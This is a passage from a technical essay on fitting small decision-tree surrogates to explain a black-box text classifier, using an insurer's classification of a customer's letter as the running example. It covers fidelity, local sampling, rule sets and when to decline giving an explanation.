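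The choice of fidelity measure in step 2 matters because, as *DeforestVis* (2023) warns, overall accuracy may be inadequate when one label is much more common than the other or when some mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose the black box labels 700 of the 1,000 test texts complaint and 300 praise. A tree with a fidelity of 93% makes 70 mistakes. If all 70 are on texts the black box labels praise, the tree matches the black box on every complaint but on only 77% of the praise. Poyiadzi and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a separate rate for each label.

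Whoever publishes the tree should put the following beside it:

- its depth, its number of leaves and the length of the path for the explained text;
- how the altered texts were made, how many there were and how much weight each received;
- its fidelity on fresh texts, overall and for each label, next to the score of a tree with no tests (70% in this example);
- the outputs of both the tree and the black box for the original text, and any single-word deletions on which they disagree;
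- how often the first test and the words on the path recurred in the refits;
- the size limit and the required fidelity, and who set them.

A customer won't want most of this, and the page they receive may need only one sentence about how often the tree is wrong. The rest should be available to anyone who helps them appeal.

Sometimes the right result is that no tree qualifies. Before reporting that, it's worth checking whether more altered texts would help. They may if fidelity is much higher on the fitted texts than on the held-out ones. If the two are similar and both too low, more texts probably won't change much. *φ-Table* (2025) found that increasing the sample for linear surrogates from 100 to 300 observations made the estimates more precise but left fidelity about the same. One dataset remained hard to fit at every sample size.

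A tree should also fail if it gives the wrong label for the original text, however good its average, or if its path keeps changing and neither a larger sample nor a smaller tree fixes that. Raising the size limit at this point just to have something to publish would be a mistake, because the readers' abilities haven't changed. In the example, if the letter's path in the depth-4 tree has four tests and an optimal search finds nothing better at depth 3, the insurer should tell the customer that no explanation with three questions or fewer matched the classifier closely enough. It can add that the best one agreed with the classifier on 91% of the altered letters, below the required 93%.

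## What can be done when no readable tree matches the classifier?

An insurer that can't find a tree of at most three tests with the required fidelity can describe fewer texts, let the tree use other features, try another kind of surrogate or replace the classifier. Each option has drawbacks, and in some cases the customer is better off without a surrogate explanation.

### Describing a smaller region

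When Poyiadzi and colleagues shrank the region a surrogate had to cover, their toy trees became simpler. Similarly, their linear surrogates for a diabetes dataset had higher fidelity in smaller regions and tended to need fewer features.

With text, one can shrink the region by limiting how many words can be removed, but too small a region can make the tree uninformative. Suppose a review has 60 distinct words, including 11 words of praise, and the black box labels it as praise as long as at least six of those 11 remain. If no version lacks more than five words, the label never changes. A tree with a single leaf then has perfect fidelity on all six million or so versions, but it shows the reader only that removing up to five words makes no difference.

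Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that an accurate, readable model of a very small region would be much use. The insurance customer, for example, wants to know how a corrected letter would fare, and that letter may differ from the original in dozens of words. They may also want to compare their treatment with a neighbour's, whose letter shares hardly a sentence with theirs. An explanation that holds only while 55 of the letter's 60 words stay in place can't help with either question.

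The size of the region can also change a feature's apparent effect. In one of the toy examples, a linear surrogate gave the first feature a positive weight in the largest region and a negative weight in smaller ones. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore propose fitting surrogates over a range of sizes and letting the user see how they change. The insurer could similarly find the largest number of deletions at which a three-test tree still reaches the required fidelity, and print that number next to the tree.

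The insurer can also choose the region to fit the customer's question. Suppose the customer wants to know whether the name of their neighbourhood, an earlier claim or the date of the accident made the letter look suspicious. Keeping or removing each of those three phrases, with the rest of the letter fixed, gives eight versions. Eight queries are therefore enough to build an exact tree with at most three tests on any path. The tree applies only to those eight versions, but that is enough to answer the customer's question.

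Many small trees can also cover a large region. *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules* (Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski, 2025) divides a dataset into regions, each defined by two typical cases with opposite labels, and fits a shallow tree in each. On one dataset, 33 regional trees with about 15 leaves each were right 95.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a single tree with 882 leaves.

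These trees predicted true labels in tabular data rather than imitating a black box, but the same division could work for surrogates. It helps someone who needs only the tree for their own case, provided they can tell which region they are in. It is much less useful for understanding all the regions, because the 33 trees have about 500 leaves in total. On an electricity dataset, the 25 regional trees together had more leaves than the single tree they replaced.

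### Sampling where the label changes

A small region also has to be in the right place. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), Laugel, Renard and colleagues applied LIME to a random forest that separates two classes of points on a plane. LIME's surrogates for three separate points had boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's own boundaries near those points ran in different directions. The surrogates also matched the forest worse close to each point than over a wider area. With tabular data, LIME samples from the whole range of the dataset and gives distant samples less weight. Laugel and colleagues think this weighting is not enough.

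Their alternative searches outwards from the explained point until it finds a point with a different label, then samples around that second point. They report better local fidelity on artificial and real tabular data.

For a text, one would first look for a small set of deletions that reverses the label. In the review with 11 words of praise, that set contains six of them. Suppose the surrogate then covers only the shortened review and the 60 versions that differ from it by one word. Restoring any of the six deleted words returns the label to praise, and no other single change does. A chain of six tests therefore matches the classifier exactly on these versions, and one sentence can replace it: "Put back any one of these six words and the label returns to praise." The weakness is that 462 different sets of six deletions reverse the label in this way, and a reader who sees only one set may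 think its six words matter more than the other five.

XPROAX, which Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, developed for text classifiers, avoids the fragments that word deletion produces. Like XSPELLS, it generates sentences from coordinates, but it searches for them step by step:

1. From a collection of real texts, pick those closest to the explained text that the black box labels differently. These are the landmarks.
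2. Generate new texts whose coordinates lie between two landmarks.
3. Where such a text still has the other label, generate more texts between it and the explained text.
4. Replace the landmarks with the closer counterfactuals found this way, and repeat until the search stops finding closer ones.
5. Keep the closest texts with each label, the same number of both.

The equal numbers are useful because a tree with no tests can't score more than 50% on such a neighbourhood. Some of the texts also contain words that the original lacks, so the surrogate can show that adding a word would affect the classifier's output. But XPROAX fits a linear surrogate, so it provides no evidence that trees would be smaller on these texts.

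The drawback, as with XSPELLS, is that the generator is itself a black box. In a later version of the work, *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) found that the explanations depended strongly on this generator. They added a method that edits texts according to which words commonly occur next to each other, and reported competitive results without the generator. This method seems the better choice when somebody may have to defend the explanation.

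### Tests on groups of words

A single test for "at least six words of praise" could replace the tree with 924 leaves. TREPAN allows such *m*-of-*n* tests, which an input passes if it meets at least *m* of *n* listed conditions.

Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) point out in *Concept Tree* that such tests can be hard to understand because a reader has to think about many combinations at once, especially if the listed conditions are unrelated. Their version of TREPAN therefore sorts the variables into groups, either with expert knowledge or by how strongly they correlate, and each test may use variables from only one group. They tried it on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, with a random forest as the black box and at most ten nodes per tree. The table shows fidelity on held-out data.

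| Variables per test | TREPAN | Expert groups | Correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 65% | 71% |
| Up to 3 | 72% | 76% | 75% |
| Up to 5 | 71% | 73% | 71% |

When a test uses only one variable, grouping shouldn't restrict the choice, so the nine-point gap in the first row gives an idea of how noisy the experiment is. The other rows show no sign that grouping reduces fidelity. It is less certain that grouping makes trees easier to read, because Renard and colleagues relied on economists' judgement and didn't test readers.

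A surrogate for the insurance letter could have one group for words about money and another for words about the accident. The software couldn't form these groups from LIME's altered texts, because random deletion makes every pair of words equally correlated. It would need ordinary letters to learn from, or a person would have to sort the words. If the insurer does the sorting and puts the name of the customer's neighbourhood in the accident group, a test on that group looks harmless. The explanation should therefore list the words in each group it uses.

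### Questions for a language model

Some recent trees test what a text means instead of which words it contains. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds trees in which every test is a yes-or-no question, written in ordinary language and answered by a language model. In the main example, the tree diagnoses tuberculosis from patients' own descriptions of their symptoms.

At each node, the algorithm starts with a neutral question, asking whether the text belongs to the positive class. It sorts the training texts by a language model's answers and measures how well the question separates the labels. A language model also compares correctly and wrongly sorted texts and suggests a better question. After several rounds, the algorithm keeps the question that separated the labels best and moves on to the next node. On text benchmarks, the trees matched or beat methods that prompt a language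 model for the label. Grari and colleagues trained the trees on true labels, but training them on a black-box classifier's labels would make them surrogates.

A single question such as "Does the writer say that a refund was refused?" can replace dozens of word tests. But while anyone can check whether a letter contains "refund", the answer to the question depends on how the language model interprets the letter, which the tree doesn't show. The answer may also change from one run to the next. At the 80% consistency that Clifford and colleagues measured, three independent answers in a row would all stay the same only 51% of the time.

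A question can also restate the whole decision without explaining it. A tree with the single question "Is this letter suspicious?" might match the insurer's classifier very well, but the customer would learn nothing from it. *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025) uses a language model to write question trees for labelling dialogue, and includes an instruction that forbids questions directly about the labels. An insurer should have a similar rule, and should print the model's answer to each question so that someone who reads "Does the letter give two different dates? Yes" can check the letter and object.

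The owner of a classifier can also take features from inside it. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers fine-tuned from language models, by translating their intermediate states into words. A feature such as "worse" is present if that word ranks highly in the translation, even if the text doesn't contain it. On five tasks with two labels each, rules over 16 such features matched 91.6% of the classifiers' decisions, compared with 74.6% for rules over 32 literal words.

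These rules are global surrogates, and the names in them can mislead readers because they look like ordinary words. In one example, both "worse" and "amazing" were active for a text that contained neither word. Gao and colleagues warn that the names stand for events inside the classifier and don't have their usual meanings. A customer who reads "worse: present" may therefore look for the word in their letter and not find it.

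### Other kinds of surrogate

If the classifier adds up evidence from many words, a linear surrogate is the natural replacement for a tree, but it still has to be short enough to read. LIME's usual cap of six or ten words would leave out some of the 11 words of praise, although all of them count equally.

Anchors searches for a few conditions under which the black box nearly always keeps its label, for example in at least 95% of altered texts that meet them, instead of describing the whole neighbourhood. In the study by Cesarini and colleagues, its short rules saved readers the most time. Unlike a sufficient reason, which concerns the tree, an anchor describes the black box itself, but it holds only statistically.

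Longer anchors are more reliable but apply to fewer texts. The table shows this for the 11 words of praise when a separate coin toss decides whether each word stays.

| Words of praise in the rule | Texts with those words that are labelled praise | Share of all altered texts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 98% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 100% | 1.6% |

A 95% requirement leads to a five-word rule, which is short enough to read, and software can check it with a few hundred queries. But any five of the 11 words would do, so there are 462 equally good anchors, and each applies to only 3% of the altered texts. Anchors are better for showing a customer what was enough to produce the label than for showing what would change it.

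A set of short rules can cover more cases. CFIRE collects the important features from many local explanations, turns frequent combinations into rules for each label, and selects a compact set. Because it builds each label's rules separately, rules for different labels can apply to the same input. On Spambase, three versions of CFIRE produced between 5 and 16 rules on average, and between 7% and 49% of the test emails matched rules for both labels. CFIRE then uses the rule that was more accurate on the reference data, but a reader who sees both rules gets two opposite explanations. Trees avoid this because every input ends in exactly one leaf.

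*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) removes rules that seldom decide a case, starting with those that decide the fewest and stopping before accuracy on the reference data falls by more than 5%. Across 14 tabular datasets, this removed 31–45% of the rules on average, depending on the version, and cut the share of cases that matched contradictory rules by about a third to a half. Agreement with the black boxes on new data hardly changed. On one dataset, though, 30–50% of cases still matched contradictory rules. Pruning is worth trying on any rule set, but it can't make one readable if every rule decides some cases, as every leaf does in the 924-leaf tree.

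### Summarising the large tree

Instead of looking for a smaller surrogate, one can keep the large one and describe it with a coarser model. Adilova and colleagues treat each path of a tree as a rule and repeatedly merge the two most similar rules with the same prediction. Suppose a surrogate contains these three paths:

- "refund" present, "thanks" present: complaint
- "refund" present, "thanks" absent, "vouchers" absent: complaint
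- "refund" present, "thanks" absent, "vouchers" present: praise

Merging the first two paths drops the conditions on "thanks" and "vouchers" and leaves the rule "if 'refund' is present, predict complaint". This rule also covers the third path, where it is wrong. Adilova and colleagues accept a merged rule if a large enough share of the paths it covers have the same prediction. In this example, two of the three do. The user sets the required share and can open any merged rule to see its exceptions.

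On a credit dataset, their hardest example, they trained a random forest of 50 trees, fitted a model of 384 rules to imitate it, and summarised those rules.

| Required share | Rules | Conditions in total | Fidelity to the 384 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 384 | 3,019 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 323 | 2,291 | 97% |
| 0.75 | 257 | 1,693 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 158 | 941 | 73% |

Even the coarsest summary has 158 rules, too many to read as a whole, and its output differs from the model's in more than a quarter of cases. The method did better on fetal heart recordings, where it reduced 109 rules to 64 with 96% fidelity. One merged rule with a single condition correctly described 881 of the 1,700 cases. A summary can therefore help when a large model treats most cases simply and is large because of the exceptions.

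The fidelity in the table compares the summary with the 384 rules, not with the random forest. Someone who wants to understand the forest has to allow for two approximations. If the surrogate agrees with the black box on a share *a* of cases, and the summary agrees with the surrogate on a share *b*, then with two labels the summary's fidelity to the black box, *F*, lies in this range:

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

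Suppose the surrogate's 384 rules matched the forest 90% of the time and the summary matched the surrogate 73% of the time (*b* = 73%). The summary would then match the forest between 63% and 83% of the time, or about 68% if the errors were independent. The lower figure applies if the summary contradicts the surrogate only where the surrogate is right. The upper figure is possible because contradicting a wrong prediction can give the right one. Anyone who publishes a summary should therefore run the black box again and measure directly how often the summary matches the forest (*F*). Otherwise, the customer sees only how well the summary matches the surrogate.

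### Changing the classifier

It is also possible to train the classifier so that small trees can imitate it. The method, called tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_n \mathcal{L}\bigl(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\bigr) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and 𝓛 measures its errors on the training examples. The penalty Ω is the average path length in a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs. Training requires calculating how a small change in θ affects the penalty, which tree-fitting doesn't allow, so a second small network is trained to estimate the path length from θ.

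Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that requiring one small tree for all inputs can make the network too simple. They instead divide the inputs into regions that experts recognise, such as surgical and medical patients, and mainly penalise the regions with the longest paths. On an artificial problem with noisy labels, the results were as follows:

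| Training | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Here the penalty improved accuracy because it kept the network from fitting the noise. It won't always do so, and Wu and colleagues note that a strong enough penalty reduces any network to guessing. On four public datasets and two medical ones, the trees still disagreed with the networks in 9–12% of cases. Wu and colleagues welcome some disagreement because it lets the network handle difficult cases in a way no small tree could. A patient or customer with a difficult case may object, since the tree may not explain the network's decision about them.

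These experiments used tables of measurements, and none tested text. The method also requires control over training, which an insurer that rents its classifier doesn't have. And it can't help a customer whose letter the old classifier has already labelled, because a tree that matches the new network explains only what the new network would do.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in a 2019 article, arguing that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, while one that sometimes disagreed would mislead somebody. She also denied that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features. If the insurer decided cases with a readable tree, the tree would show exactly how it reached the decision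 on each letter, so nobody would need to check its fidelity.

The usual reply is that text is different, because single words are poor features. Gao and colleagues' results partly support this. Their fine-tuned classifiers labeled 85.5–98.0% of test texts correctly, depending on the task, while the rules over 32 words matched the classifiers' decisions only 74.6% of the time. The second figure measures fidelity rather than accuracy, but the two were probably close, because the rules repeated about half of the classifiers' errors and corrected the rest. A gap of ten points or more would matter to the people whose letters the readable model misclassified.

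But the comparison is somewhat unfair to readable models. Gao and colleagues fitted the word rules to imitate a classifier, using a vocabulary of only 32 words. A model trained on the true labels might do better. Grari and colleagues show that a readable tree can compete with direct prompting on text, though only when a language model answers each question. For text, Rudin's advice seems strongest where a word-based model comes close to the best classifier on the task. An insurer should train a word-based model to check this before it buys a black box.

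### Declining to explain

A surrogate doesn't have to explain every text. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes trees that handle some inputs and pass the rest to a black box. On a collection of bird photographs, a tree of depth 8 that tested named features matched the accuracy of a model with a neural network in place of the tree. The tree gave a sufficient explanation for 57% of the data and passed the rest to the black box.

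The same idea can make part of a surrogate usable. Suppose the insurer's depth-3 tree has a fidelity of 91% because one leaf, which holds a fifth of the altered letters, agrees with the classifier only 65% of the time, while the other leaves agree 97.5% of the time. The insurer can mark the bad leaf "no explanation" and use the rest, which easily meets the required 93%. The insurer should confirm this on fresh letters. If the customer's own letter falls into the bad leaf, though, the tree can't reliably explain the classifier's decision.

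Declining to give an explanation is the right choice when the available ones fail a requirement set in advance and the reader would have to act on one without being able to check it. The customer with a single appeal is in that position, but a developer who can query the classifier isn't.

If the insurer decides not to give a surrogate explanation, it can still offer a counterfactual that it has confirmed on the classifier, or show the letter to a person with the authority to overrule the classifier.

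An insurer might also refuse to explain a decision because refusing is convenient, finding that no tree is "faithful enough" whenever the best one mentions the customer's neighbourhood. Fixed criteria make this harder, as does publishing how often the insurer declines and for which groups of customers. If it declines often, the classifier becomes difficult to defend. Adilova and colleagues read the European Union's data protection law as giving people a right to explanations of decisions made by AI systems. Where that right applies and the insurer can't provide an explanation another way, it shouldn't leave the decision to that classifier.
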